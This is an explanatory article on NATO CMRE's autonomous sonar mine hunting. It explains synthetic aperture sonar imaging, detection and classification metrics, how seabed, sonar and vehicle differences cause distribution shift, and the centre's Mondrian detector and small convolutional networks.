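# Distribution shift in machine-learned sonar mine hunting at NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation

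## What does the La Spezia centre do, and how does a robot find a mine with sonar?

Mine hunting is the search of the seabed for naval mines, so that a navy can remove them or send its ships another way. Navies search mostly with sonar because light travels only a short distance through murky coastal water. The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), a NATO laboratory in La Spezia, Italy, builds neural networks that look for mines in sonar images. It runs them aboard autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), untethered robot submarines that carry out a mission without a pilot. Each network learns from images of particular seabeds, seas and targets, taken with a particular sonar. When the vehicle works somewhere else, the network may miss more mines or raise more false alarms. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes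 in use.

### The centre

NATO opened the laboratory on 2 May 1959 as the SACLANT ASW Research Centre, to advise the Supreme Allied Commander Atlantic (SACLANT) on anti-submarine warfare (ASW). According to CMRE's *History*, it became the SACLANT Undersea Research Centre in 1987, the NATO Undersea Research Centre in 2003 and CMRE in 2012, when it also became an executive body of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. By the 1990s it was developing high-frequency acoustics for mine countermeasures (MCM), the operations that find, identify and remove or avoid sea mines. After 2003 it worked on synthetic aperture sonar and underwater autonomy, and its mine hunting now depends on both.

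CMRE kept its name and status in 2026. Its *Annual report 2025*, published that April, places it under the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. Its equipment is changing faster than its organisation. CMRE's *NATO Invests in Future Maritime Technology and Experimentation* (2026) describes new funding for computing and unmanned test beds, and a separate programme to modernise an ageing fleet of unmanned vehicles and sensors.

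The centre is funded by its customers and aims to break even. According to CMRE's *Financial Overview*, annual revenue exceeded €35 million in both 2023 and 2024, and more than 80% of annual revenue comes from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance's future forces. The same command funds the mine-warfare programme.

CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare* makes the case for that programme with an episode from the 1991 Gulf War. A Manta mine that had cost a few tens of thousands of dollars put the cruiser USS Princeton, a two-year-old, $2 billion ship, out of action. Clearing mines is slow and dangerous, so the programme aims to take the human operator out of the minefield. *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reported that unmanned systems are meant to spare divers but that some cases still need a person.

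### The steps of a hunt

A hunt begins with a survey of the whole area. For this the centre uses MUSCLE, a Bluefin-21 AUV with a synthetic aperture sonar from Thales. The vehicle runs back and forth along long parallel tracks. Onboard software adjusts the spacing between tracks to match how well the sonar performs in the conditions that day, so that the scanned strips leave no gaps. In the vehicle's early years, the crew had to recover it and copy off its data after each run, as the centre's engineer Rob Been told Marine Technology News' *NATO employs MUSCLE Memory to Find Mines* (2019). Onboard processors now form and analyse the images during the mission.

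Detection and classification come next, also aboard MUSCLE, using software called automatic target recognition (ATR). A detector scans each image and cuts out suspicious patches. A classifier then scores each patch as mine or not mine. Most patches hold clutter, which is anything on the seabed that is not a target but may resemble one, such as a rock or debris. A patch that scores above a set threshold becomes a mine-like contact (MILCO), an object that still has to be identified.

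The work has two stages, detection and classification, because mines are rare. Gerg and Williams (2018) report in *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* that the ratio of background to targets in sonar data is usually about 1000 to 1. In their data from MUSCLE, a detector reduced this to about 10 to 1. This left about 56,000 patches for the classifier, each 5 metres square, from thirteen naval exercises.

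MUSCLE may pass the same object several times, and its estimate of its own position drifts, so one mine can appear as several contacts in slightly different places. Clustering software merges these contacts. In *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance*, Dugelay, Williams and colleagues (2019) give an example in which thirteen detections become six clusters, four real targets and two false alarms. Merging cannot recover a target that the ATR never flagged or that it scored below the threshold, and the paper mentions both failures.

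Other vehicles take the second look. MUSCLE reports its contacts by acoustic modem to a buoy, which relays them to the ship, and it can also task another vehicle directly. Black CAT (the Black Collaborative Autonomy Testbed), a second Bluefin-21, returns to a contact to find the object again and gather more information about it. It carries a forward-looking sonar at 900 kHz, a multibeam echo sounder at 2.25 MHz and an optical camera. BIONDo (the Bi-modal Identification Or Neutralisation Demonstrator) is a SPARUS vehicle with an acoustic camera, a very high-frequency sonar that produces something close to a picture at short range. Its task is identification, which means establishing what the object is.

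Neutralisation, the last step, means destroying the mine or making it harmless. The centre's experiments cover the hunt up to identification but only simulate neutralisation, using BIONDo to imitate the behaviour of a vehicle that would do it.

If the classifier mistakes a rock for a mine early in this chain, Black CAT makes a wasted trip but reveals the error. Mistaking a mine for a rock is more serious because no vehicle goes back to check, and the error may stay hidden until a ship passes.

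### How the sonar forms an image

MUSCLE's sonar sends a pulse of sound across the seabed, at right angles to the vehicle's track, and records the echoes. An echo that arrives after a time t comes from a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second, and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from the sonar's nominal maximum range of 140 metres takes just under a fifth of a second to arrive.

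How finely the sonar can separate two objects at slightly different distances depends on the bandwidth of the pulse, B, which is the spread of frequencies in it. The sonar transmits a chirp, a pulse that sweeps through those frequencies, and then compares the returning sound with a copy of the chirp. This matched filter squeezes each long echo into a spike about 1/B seconds wide. Two objects a distance d apart return echoes 2d/c seconds apart. Setting 2d/c equal to 1/B gives the smallest distance the sonar can resolve:

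d = c / 2B

Gerg and Williams give MUSCLE's centre frequency as 300 kHz and its bandwidth as 60 kHz. The range resolution is then 1,500 / (2 × 60,000) metres, or 1.25 cm, so a 5-metre patch spans 400 resolution cells in range. *Resolution Measurement for SAS* (2019), a conference paper from the sonar maker Kraken, says that adequate target classification typically requires a resolution of 5 cm. A bandwidth of 15 kHz would be enough for that.

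The cell is 1.25 cm long when measured along the slanting line from sonar to seabed. Measured along the bottom, it is longer by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the sound's path and the vertical. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) gives this correction for radar, which has the same geometry. For a sonar 15 metres above a flat bottom, the cell is about 1.8 cm long at a spot 15 metres to the side, and almost exactly 1.25 cm far out.

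Fine resolution along the track is harder to get. An ordinary side-scan sonar's beam widens with distance, so its images blur with range. A narrower beam needs a longer array or a higher frequency, but arrays longer than one or two metres are hard to fit on an AUV, and high frequencies fade quickly in water. Hydro International's *Synthetic Aperture Sonar Challenges* (2008) put the limit for 10 cm resolution at a range of about 50 metres, even with the best side-scan sonars of the time.

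Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) gets round this by using the vehicle's motion. The sonar pings repeatedly as it moves, and each spot on the seabed lies within the beam for many pings in a row. For each spot, a computer adds up the echoes from all those positions as if one long array had recorded them together. The addition has to be coherent, meaning it uses the phase of each echo (where the wave is in its cycle) as well as its strength. Echoes from that spot then reinforce one another, and those from elsewhere largely cancel.

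A synthetic aperture sonar's along-track resolution is about half the length of its sonar element, regardless of range or wavelength. An element of length D sends out a beam about λ/D radians wide, where λ is the wavelength. At range R, the beam covers a stretch of seabed about λR/D long. A given spot stays in the beam while the sonar travels that same distance, so the synthetic array can also be about λR/D long. An array of length L resolves about λR/2L, and substituting λR/D for L gives D/2. A more distant spot stays in the beam for longer, which lengthens the synthetic array by just enough to make up for the distance. *A New Framework for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Micronavigation* (2017) gives the same D/2, and *Neural Volumetric Reconstruction for Coherent Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (2023) also describes along-track resolution as independent of range and wavelength. For example, suppose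 an element is 5 cm long, which is a round number and not MUSCLE's actual figure. At 300 kHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so at a range of 140 metres the synthetic array would be 14 metres long and would resolve 2.5 cm. A real array one metre long would resolve about 70 cm at that range.

The sonar must sample its track densely, about every quarter of an element's length in the 2017 framework, and must wait for the far echoes before it pings again. With a single 5 cm element and a range of 140 metres, this would limit the vehicle to about 7 cm per second. MUSCLE can travel at 3.5 knots, or 1.8 metres per second, and move a third of a metre while an echo returns from maximum range, because its sonar has thirty-two channels and each ping yields samples at many positions. Coherent addition also requires an estimate of the sonar's path that is accurate to within a fraction of the 5 mm wavelength,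 because errors in the estimate smear the image.

A wider sonar strip lets the robot search the seabed faster. At 1.8 metres per second, it covers about 0.9 square kilometres an hour with a 140-metre strip and about 0.3 with a 50-metre strip.

An object that stands up from the seabed produces two marks in the finished image. The side facing the sonar sends back a strong echo and appears as a bright patch, the highlight. The object blocks sound from reaching the seabed behind it, which appears as a dark patch, the shadow. On a flat bottom, an object of height h at a horizontal distance r from a sonar at height H casts a shadow of length hr/(H − h). With the sonar 15 metres up, an object half a metre high has a shadow about 2 metres long at 60 metres and about 4 metres long at 120 metres. The shadow often shows an object's outline better than the highlight does, and operators look for the two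 together. Gerg and Williams found a similar arrangement of highlight and shadow in the final-layer weights of a network that they had trained on MUSCLE images.

### Measures of performance

To score a mine hunter, researchers need ground truth: the known positions and types of the objects on the seabed, usually dummy mines they have laid themselves. Probability of detection is the chance that the detector flags a mine in the area it has surveyed. Probability of classification is the chance that the classifier recognises a flagged mine as mine-like. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance of finding a mine. If the detector catches 95% of mines and the classifier recognises 90% of those, the system finds 85.5%, or about 17 in 20. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the source specifies which of these three quantities it refers to.

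"False alarm rate" can mean the number of false contacts per square kilometre, which determines how many wasted trips the second vehicle makes. It can also mean the fraction of clutter patches that the classifier wrongly labels as mine-like.

That fraction depends on the threshold. At a lower threshold, the classifier accepts more mines but also more rocks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of mines accepted against the share of clutter accepted at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen mine scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

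Gerg and Williams used the area under the ROC curve because it does not depend on the number of clutter patches per target. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers but less useful for planning a mission. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of targets and 5% of clutter. On their test data, with 1,627 targets and 23,099 clutter patches, it would find about 1,550 targets and raise about 1,150 false alarms. On a seabed with a hundred clutter patches per target, its ROC curve would be the same, but it would raise about five false alarms for every target it found.

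The area also summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas a vehicle at sea uses a single threshold that someone chose using older data. If a new seabed lowered the scores of mines and clutter by the same amount, their ranking and the area would not change, but some mines that used to clear the threshold would now fall below it.

### Distribution shift and its forms

Each sonar patch x has a true label y, either mine or clutter. The training data are a sample from a joint probability distribution P_train(x, y), which describes how often each combination of patch and label occurs. Patches from a mission come from P_deploy(x, y), and distribution shift means that this differs from P_train(x, y). A joint distribution can be split in two ways, each showing a different kind of change. The first is P(x)P(y|x), how often each image occurs times the chance that such an image has a given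 label. The second is P(y)P(x|y), how often each label occurs times the chance that an object with that label produces a given image.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an image, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on flat sand might be given patches from a field of sand ripples. A patch containing a mine should still be labelled as a mine, but the network has trained on few or no images like it.

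Gerg and Williams found signs of such differences by accident. They plotted the features that their networks had computed for each patch in two dimensions and coloured the points by naval exercise. One network had received both the ordinary image and its power spectral density, a measure of how much coarse and fine texture the image contains. Its points clustered by exercise, although its input did not include which exercise a patch came from, while the points from a network that received only the ordinary image did not cluster this way. Gerg and Williams suggested that the cause might be sediment type, bottom texture, or signal-processing settings that varied between exercises, but they did not establish which. If the settings were responsible, images can differ between exercises even when the seabed is the same.

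**The share of mines changes.** In label shift, P(y) differs while P(x|y) stays the same: mines look as they always did, and so does clutter, but the mix is new. This happened in the same data. The exercises of 2008 to 2013, which served for training, had about 10 clutter patches per target, and those of 2014 to 2017, which served for testing, had about 14. Take a patch that has an even chance of being a target in the earlier mix. In the later mix, by Bayes' rule, an identical patch has a chance of about 41%. The ranking of patches survives a pure change of this kind, and with it the ROC curve, but a threshold that suited the old mix no longer suits the new one. (Gerg and Williams also balanced the two classes during training, a common remedy for scarce targets, so their networks' raw scores would not be true probabilities in either mix.)

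In concept shift, the relation between image and label, P(y|x), changes, so the same image now needs a different label. Suppose every oil drum in the training data was rubbish and was labelled clutter. If an enemy then packs drums with explosives and sinks them in a shipping lane, a classifier that learned the training data perfectly will still label them clutter.

A new sea can bring all of these changes at once, and each needs a different fix. If the share of mines changes, moving the threshold may be enough, provided someone can estimate the new share. Unfamiliar images require training data that resemble them. More sonar images of the drums would help only if somebody had also found out what was inside them.

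## Why does the same mine look different on another seabed or in another sea?

A sonar image of a mine also depends on the seabed around it, the water above it and the path of the vehicle. If any of these changes, the image patch the classifier receives changes too, even though the mine is the same. Some of the changes disappear when the vehicle passes again on another heading, with another sonar or on a steadier track. Others appear in every image of the site, and the classifier can handle them only if its training images contained something similar.

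### Shadow length

The earlier formula for a shadow's length used distances along the seabed, but a sonar measures distance along the slanting path of the sound. Take a sonar at altitude a above a flat seabed, and an object of height h whose top is at slant range R, the straight-line distance from the sonar. The ray of sound that just clears the top drops by a − h over the distance R. To reach the seabed it must drop by a further h, and at the same slope this takes a distance L. So L/h = R/(a − h), which gives

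L = hR/(a − h)

Fawcett and Connors (2014), in *Lessons learned from the DSTO Sonar ATR Challenge*, used this formula to set the shadow length in a template for finding mines in Australian side-scan images. If the tip of the shadow lands on something at height z, the ray drops only h − z, and the shadow shortens to (h − z)R/(a − h).

Here is what the two formulas give for a mine half a metre high and a sonar 10 metres above the bottom:

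| Where the mine lies | Slant range | Shadow length |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sand | 60 m | 3.2 m |
| Flat sand | 120 m | 6.3 m |
| Ripples 10 cm high, shadow ending on a crest | 60 m | 2.5 m |
| Mud, with the mine sunk halfway in | 60 m | 1.5 m |
| Seagrass 30 cm tall | 60 m | 1.3 m |

The seagrass figure assumes that the leaves stand upright and return enough sound to show in the image. The altitude is also an assumption, but a realistic one for MUSCLE. *Modeling the effect of random roughness on synthetic aperture sonar image statistics* (Lyons, Olson and Hansen, 2022) analyses an image that MUSCLE made off Tellaro, near La Spezia, in 2010. The grazing angle, which is the angle between the sound's path and the seabed, fell from about 14 degrees at a range of 40 metres to about 4 degrees at 145 metres. This implies an altitude of about 10 metres.

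These differences affect software that uses the shadow to classify objects. Fawcett and Connors gave one of their classifiers an estimate of each object's height, computed from its highlight and shadow. The flat-seabed formula would give a height of about 20 cm for the mine with the 1.3-metre shadow in seagrass.

### Sand ripples and the vehicle's heading

Waves and currents shape sand into ripples, rows of roughly parallel ridges. Each ridge produces a highlight and a shadow, as a mine does. At 60 metres, a ridge 10 cm high casts a shadow about 0.6 metres long. In *On sand ripple detection in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (2010), Williams and Coiras, researchers at the centre, found ripples automatically by searching for three highlight-shadow pairs in a row, at different orientations and spacings. The repetition helps to distinguish ripples from a mine, which normally produces a single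 pair, but it is interrupted where a crest stops or forks.

Ripples can also hide a target. Crawford and Skarke, in *Automatic detection of sand ripple features in sidescan sonar imagery*, explain that the shadows of the crests merge with the target's shadow and distort it or break it up. Even trained operators then miss targets and raise more false alarms. In their data from Brest Harbour, in France, the crests were 1.9 metres apart. If those ridges were 10 cm high, their shadows would darken about a third of the seabed at 60 metres from a sonar 10 metres up, and almost two thirds at 120 metres, leaving little bright ground for a mine's shadow to stand out against. Crawford and Skarke suggested that the density of broken and forked crests might measure how hard a rippled seabed is to search, but left open whether it predicts ATR performance.

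The sonar's heading also made a large difference in the Brest data. A towed side-scan sonar passed a 2.3-metre-long cylinder at a range of about 40 metres, on headings 15 degrees apart around the full compass. The ripples showed clearly when the track ran parallel to their crests, but when it ran at right angles to them, the ripples almost vanished from the image and the software for measuring them found none. The sound leaves the sonar at right angles to the track, so on a parallel track it strikes each ridge face-on, while on a perpendicular track it travels along the ridges and meets hardly any change of slope.

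Synthetic aperture images show the same effect. Johnson and Lyons, in *Simulation of rippled sand synthetic aperture sonar imagery*, compared simulated images with real ones from trials near La Spezia and Panama City, Florida, at angles of about 6, 69 and 86 degrees between the track and the ripple crests. The ripples lost contrast as the angle approached 90 degrees. At 86 degrees, some bright specks remained between the crests, perhaps from shells or sand dollars.

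Surveying across the crests therefore removes most of the ripple pattern, as long as the ripples share one direction. A vehicle that measures this direction in its own images could choose its own heading. But a new heading also changes the view of the mine. A cylinder has a long highlight and a wide shadow when seen from the side, but both are small when it is seen from the end. *SCTD 3.0* (2026), which introduces a dataset of sonar images from marine surveys, notes that objects on a real seabed lie in random poses. The heading that suppresses the ripples may therefore show the cylinder end-on.

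### Buried mines and the sonar's frequency

A mine can sink into soft mud, or moving sand can cover it. A 300 kHz sonar like MUSCLE's then has little or nothing to image, because high frequencies fade quickly in sediment. Sand also reflects most of the sound that arrives at grazing angles below a critical value, because sound travels faster in sand than in water. The cosine of this critical angle equals the speed of sound in water divided by its speed in the sand. Silts and clays have no critical angle. For sand off the island of Elba, Lyons and colleagues used a speed 1.12 times that in water, which gives a critical angle of about 27 degrees. If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, its sound arrives below that angle everywhere beyond a range of 22 metres.

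Lower frequencies can reach some buried objects. In *Detection of buried targets using a synthetic aperture sonar*, Williams, Thorsos and colleagues (2002) detected cylinders buried 15 and 50 cm deep with a 20 kHz sonar, even below the critical angle. In separate measurements, buried spheres showed clearly at steep angles but generally not below the critical angle. The paper suggests that ripples may have scattered some of the sound down into the sand. If so, ripples could help to reveal a buried mine, even though they can hide one lying on the sand. SERDP's *Sediment Volume Search Sonar Development* (2021), a report to a US defence research programme, describes a sonar built to find buried munitions, which forms three-dimensional images of them from a shallow-draft boat.

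A low frequency blurs shadows, however, because the sonar views an object over a wider range of angles. The object's shadow points in a slightly different direction from each position along the synthetic array. *Image enhancement in synthetic aperture sonar* (Hansen, Groen and Callow) lists shadows and glints among the features that change with the viewing angle. For the 5 cm sonar element in the earlier example, the viewing angle varies by λ/D, or 0.1 radians at 300 kHz and 0.3 radians at 100 kHz. This moves the tip of a 6.3-metre shadow by about 0.6 metres at 300 kHz and 1.9 metres at 100 kHz. Bellettini and Pinto (2009), in *Design and Experimental Results of a 300-kHz Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, chose 300 kHz for the centre's sonar partly to reduce this blur, and designed for grazing angles of at least about 6 degrees to keep the shadows short. A vehicle 10 metres above the bottom reaches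 that limit at a range of about 96 metres.

Sonars also differ in how finely they image a mine. During MANEX'13, a trial the centre organised in 2013, a Norwegian HUGIN vehicle surveyed fine sand off Elba, in about 42 metres of water, with a 100 kHz synthetic aperture sonar. Its images had a range resolution of about 3.5 cm, compared with about 1.5 cm for MUSCLE's images from Tellaro. A mine half a metre across would span about 14 resolution cells in HUGIN's images and 33 in MUSCLE's. If a network were trained on images from one sonar, the same mine would appear in coarser or finer detail in images from the other.

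Lyons and colleagues compared the Elba images with MUSCLE's 300 kHz images, but the MUSCLE images were taken over a different seabed three years earlier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency on the background. Isolating that effect requires imaging the same place with several sonars.

The centre's MANEX'14 trial, off Levanto on the same coast as La Spezia, brought several sonars to one site. Marine Technology News reported that the site ranged from flat sand through ripples to heavy clutter and would be challenging for ATR. MUSCLE, the Norwegian synthetic aperture sonar and a side-scan sonar covered five bands, centred on 25, 72.5, 100, 300 and 900 kHz. *Assessment of mine hunting performance evaluation parameters across multiple side-looking sonar systems* used the data to test a Norwegian model that predicts how well a mine hunt is going, partly from measurements made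 during the survey. The aim was to test whether those measurements agree across sonars and frequencies. If they disagree, a navy cannot use one sonar's rating of a seabed's difficulty to plan a search with another.

### Range, surface echoes and an unsteady vehicle

Even uniform sand looks rougher farther from the sonar. Sand has gentle slopes, and those that tilt towards the sonar return more sound than those that tilt away. In the scattering model of Lyons and colleagues, the echo at shallow angles grows roughly as the fourth power of the sine of the grazing angle. They fitted a typical slope of 4.5 degrees to the Tellaro image. By this rule, a patch tilted that much towards the sonar is about three times as bright as level sand where the grazing angle is 14 degrees, and about twenty times as bright farther out, where the angle is 4 degrees.

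Lyons and colleagues measured this texture with the scintillation index, the variance of the echo's intensity divided by the square of its mean. The index is 1 for ordinary speckle, the random grain in any coherent image of a featureless surface. It rose with range at Elba, at Tellaro and off Florida, but at Tellaro it levelled off at long range as noise began to dominate. They advise taking range into account when setting an ATR detector's threshold, since a fixed threshold would give different results for the same sand at different ranges.

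Shadows also fade with range. A perfect shadow contains no echo from the seabed, so its only brightness comes from noise. Cook and Brown, in *Analysis of Shadow Contrast for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, define contrast as seabed echo plus noise, divided by noise. When the two are equal, the contrast is 2, or 3 decibels. On a weakly reflecting bottom at long range, contrast can approach 1, and the shadow disappears. Bellettini and Pinto measured contrast of more than 5 decibels at ranges of up to 170 metres in 20 metres of water, so the seabed echo was still at least twice as strong as the noise. At very short range, an object is almost directly below the sonar and casts hardly any shadow. A second track that puts the object in the middle of the strip avoids both extremes.

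In shallow water, sound that bounces off the surface can fill in a mine's shadow, an effect navies call multipath. If the water is 20 metres deep and the sonar is 10 metres above the bottom, sound that bounces off the surface once, on its way out or back, travels as far on that leg as if the sonar were at its mirror image, 30 metres above the bottom. At a range of 60 metres, such an echo from open seabed arrives at the same moment as a direct echo from a spot about 3 metres farther away. If that spot lies in a mine's shadow, the image shows sound there anyway.

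Geilhufe, Hansen and colleagues report in *Through-the-sensor sharpness estimation for synthetic aperture sonar images* that processing can do little about multipath once it is in the data. Multipath therefore has to be reduced before the sonar records it. Bellettini and Pinto used several narrow vertical beams to keep sound away from the surface. In *Robust synthetic aperture sonar for autonomous underwater vehicles*, Hansen recommends that the vehicle choose its depth to suit the conditions, overlap its pings more and run its tracks closer together.

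The vehicle also has to detect where the data are bad, and brightness is a poor guide. Hansen shows a survey line, with the vehicle 5 metres down and the seabed at about 18 metres, where some areas were bright but had low coherence. The range over which coherence was good varied widely along the line. Coherence measures how well two receivers' recordings of an echo match, on a scale from 0 to 1. A coherence of γ corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of γ/(1 − γ), so 0.9 means nine times as much signal as noise and 0.5 means equal amounts. *Challenges in Seafloor Imaging and Mapping With Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Hansen, Callow and colleagues, 2011) also used coherence to map the sonar's valid range.

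Errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own motion damage the image differently. Geilhufe and colleagues took a sharp image from the Oslofjord, in Norway, and processed the same data again with deliberate errors. They also simulated a single strong reflector at 60 metres:

- The smallest error in the speed of sound widened the along-track resolution of the simulated reflector from 2.8 to 6.4 cm. In the real image, an error of 10 metres per second also moved objects by about a metre at maximum range.
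- The smallest error in forward motion widened the resolution to 5.1 cm.
- An error of 0.2 degrees in heading left the resolution alone but put phantom echoes beside large structures on the seabed and weakened the contrast between highlight and shadow.

A classifier could therefore receive an image in which the mine is smeared or has a false object beside it, even on a seabed like those in its training data. These faults are easier to correct than multipath. The speed of sound changes slowly, and the vehicle can measure it. When a sideways current makes the vehicle point away from its direction of travel, Hansen suggests running with or against the current, or faster. *SCTD 3.0* warns that very rough seas can still ruin the image.

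### Clutter that stays in the image

Another pass may show a rock from a more useful side, but a rocky seabed still has many rocks that can resemble mines. Fawcett and Connors used a template of a bright rectangle followed by a dark one, and rocks and coral matched it well. They thought this was probably why the template did little to improve detection in the Australian images. Man-made debris can also resemble mines. A discarded tyre can look like a round mine until an operator compares their shadows, according to Georgia Tech's *Synthetic Aperture Sonar to Help Navy Hunt Sea Mines* (2014), and that comparison needs a clear shadow.

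Seagrass produces its own sonar echoes, which can hide a mine's outline. *Synthetic Aperture Sonar Seabed Environment Dataset (SASSED)* (Cobb, 2022) provides 129 public US Navy sonar images of hard sand, mud, seagrass, rock and ripples. The labels are uncertain because people outlined the textures by hand and nobody checked them against the actual seabed. A network trained on these labels would learn which textures look alike to a person, and that grouping may not match what is on the seabed.

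The remaining remedy for seabeds like these is training data, and one image of each place may not be enough. *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* (Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a network's description of a patch of seabed changes when the patch is imaged again. The study used 12,686 patches around a Norwegian coral reef, each 8.25 metres square, which one vehicle had imaged at least twice on the same survey. A network trained on ordinary photographs turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. The reliability score is 1 if two images of a patch give identical embeddings, and 0 if the embeddings differ as much as those of two random patches.

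The score was 0.20, and a network trained on sonar images did no better, at 0.16. The embeddings separated coral from other seabed well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but classifications of the same patch from two looks agreed only slightly more than two independent classifications of the same accuracy would. Differences in viewing geometry that affected all patches alike explained less than a tenth of the variation between looks, so correcting every image for heading and range by one general rule would remove little of it. The survey did not test mine detection, and a network trained to find mines might learn features that vary less between looks. But if mine images vary as much, training a classifier for a new seabed will take several looks at each target.

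Labelled images are scarce even without that requirement. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) used a collection they describe as large, which came from three locations.

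## How do the centre's neural networks tell mines from clutter?

A sonar image from MUSCLE typically covers about 50 by 110 metres of seabed. At 1.5 cm per pixel, it contains about 24 million pixels, and a mine half a metre wide takes up only about 1,100 of them. The centre's detector, Mondrian, cuts out small patches that have roughly the right pattern of light and dark. A convolutional neural network (CNN) then classifies the patches, using small image filters that it has learned and combining their outputs into a decision.

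### The Mondrian detector

The Mondrian detection algorithm tests directly for a highlight with a shadow behind it. It averages the echo intensity over several small areas of the image and compares the averages with thresholds. One area must be bright enough to be a highlight, and another, usually larger, must be dark enough to be a shadow. *Through-the-sensor performance estimation of the Mondrian detection algorithm in sonar imagery* (Gips and Williams, 2019) works out how often such tests give the right answer.

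The averaging reduces the effect of speckle. On featureless sand, about 14% of single pixels are more than twice as bright as the mean. The average of 100 independent pixels typically strays from the mean by only about 10%, so it almost never reaches twice the mean by chance. Gips and Williams modelled the highlight, shadow and background with gamma distributions, a family of curves that describes averages of speckle well, and derived formulas for the chance that a mine fails the tests and the chance that empty seabed passes them. An engineer can use these formulas to set the thresholds for a chosen balance between missed mines and false alarms. Averaging helps less on ripples, because neighbouring pixels on a ridge are bright together.

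The balance has to favour false alarms. The classifier can reject a rock that Mondrian has flagged, but it never receives a mine that Mondrian has passed over. Williams (2018), in *Exploiting phase information in synthetic aperture sonar images for target classification*, lists the patches from five of the centre's trials:

| Trial site and year | Area (km²) | Target patches | Clutter patches | Clutter patches per km² |
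|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassola, Italy, 2014 | 38.9 | 375 | 77,222 | 1,990 |
| Ostend, Belgium, 2015 | 22.6 | 52 | 46,832 | 2,070 |
| Cartagena, Spain, 2015 | 55.5 | 357 | 43,847 | 790 |
| Hyères, France, 2016 | 43.8 | 71 | 23,366 | 530 |
| Patras, Greece, 2017 | 19.4 | 72 | 4,058 | 210 |

Mondrian keeps about six patches per image on average, so it discards almost all of the seabed. But a square kilometre off Ostend produced ten times as many false alarms as one off Patras.

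Overall, there were about 211 clutter patches for every target. Gerg and Williams, whose test data came from the same five trials, had only 14 per target. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from looser detector settings or another way of selecting patches. The mix of mines and clutter a classifier receives therefore depends on the detector and data selection as well as the sea.

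Mondrian also has to be fast. MUSCLE travels 50 metres in about 28 seconds. If the short side of the image lies along the track, the software has only that long to search one image before the next is ready, and the same vehicle has to form the images too. In *Fast target detection in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (Williams, 2015), an earlier detector from the centre saved time in two ways:

- It first computed an integral image, in which each entry is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of it. The sum over any rectangle then takes four look-ups and three additions or subtractions, whatever the rectangle's size. The same shortcut works for Mondrian's averages.
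- It ran its tests as a cascade, in which each stage passes on only part of the image, so the slower tests run on a small remainder.

The 2015 detector needed no training data because it adapted to the images as the vehicle collected them. Williams tested it on nearly 30,000 images from six sea experiments. Image quality and seabed conditions had the largest effect on whether it found a target, so a detector can do worse on a new seabed even if it was never trained on earlier ones.

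### The first neural networks

A rock can pass Mondrian's tests as easily as a mine can. Engineers used to separate the two by choosing features for a classifier to measure, such as an object's height or its match to a template. A CNN instead learns its features from labelled patches. David Williams introduced CNNs at the centre with *Underwater target classification in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (2016). According to Dugelay and colleagues, this made the centre the first to use them in underwater mine countermeasures.

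Each filter in a CNN is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network places the grid over part of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the products and adds one more number, the bias. Repeating this at every position produces a new image, called a feature map, with high values where the original resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters, to reduce its errors on the labelled patches.

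People can recognise some of what the centre's networks learned. In networks that Williams trained on ordinary sonar images, the first layer's filters separated highlight, shadow and background by brightness. In one of Gerg and Williams's feature plots, spheres, wedges and cylinders fell in different places, although the network's task was only to separate targets from clutter.

### Sonar images or photographs

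Many groups take a network already trained on photographs and train it further on sonar images. Its early layers respond to edges and corners, which also occur in sonar images. The centre instead trained its networks from scratch on its own MUSCLE images, collected over about a decade. According to Dugelay and colleagues, it did so because knowledge of sonar let it design much smaller networks that still classified well, and because designing its own networks left it free to use inputs other than an ordinary picture.

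One such input is phase, which is needed to form the image but which most software discards before classification. Williams trained three networks on phase alone, and they classified well above chance in all five trials in the table. One test patch showed a cylinder among sand ripples, its highlight blending into the background. The phase image looked like noise to a person, but some second-layer feature maps outlined the cylinder's shadow.

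Gerg and Williams tested the alternative with VGGnet, a network trained on 1.1 million photographs. VGGnet takes colour images, so they copied each grey sonar image into all three colour channels, then trained the network further on MUSCLE data. It reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.989, compared with 0.984 for a small network trained from scratch on the same images. This means a random piece of clutter scored higher than a random target 1.1% of the time instead of 1.6%. The difference was statistically significant, but both areas may be slightly too high because Gerg and Williams used the test data to decide when to stop training. The small network reached 0.988 when they also gave it the power spectral density, the measure of coarse and fine texture.

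The photographs did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly. The size of the centre's networks and its choice of inputs are stronger arguments for its approach.

### A network with 2,169 parameters

Williams described one of these "tiny" networks in detail in *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* (Williams, 2023), after moving to Pennsylvania State University. A variant of Mondrian that he calls "essentially an energy detector" selected the patches from data collected by two unnamed synthetic aperture sonars. It picks out strong echoes, and the network recognises shapes.

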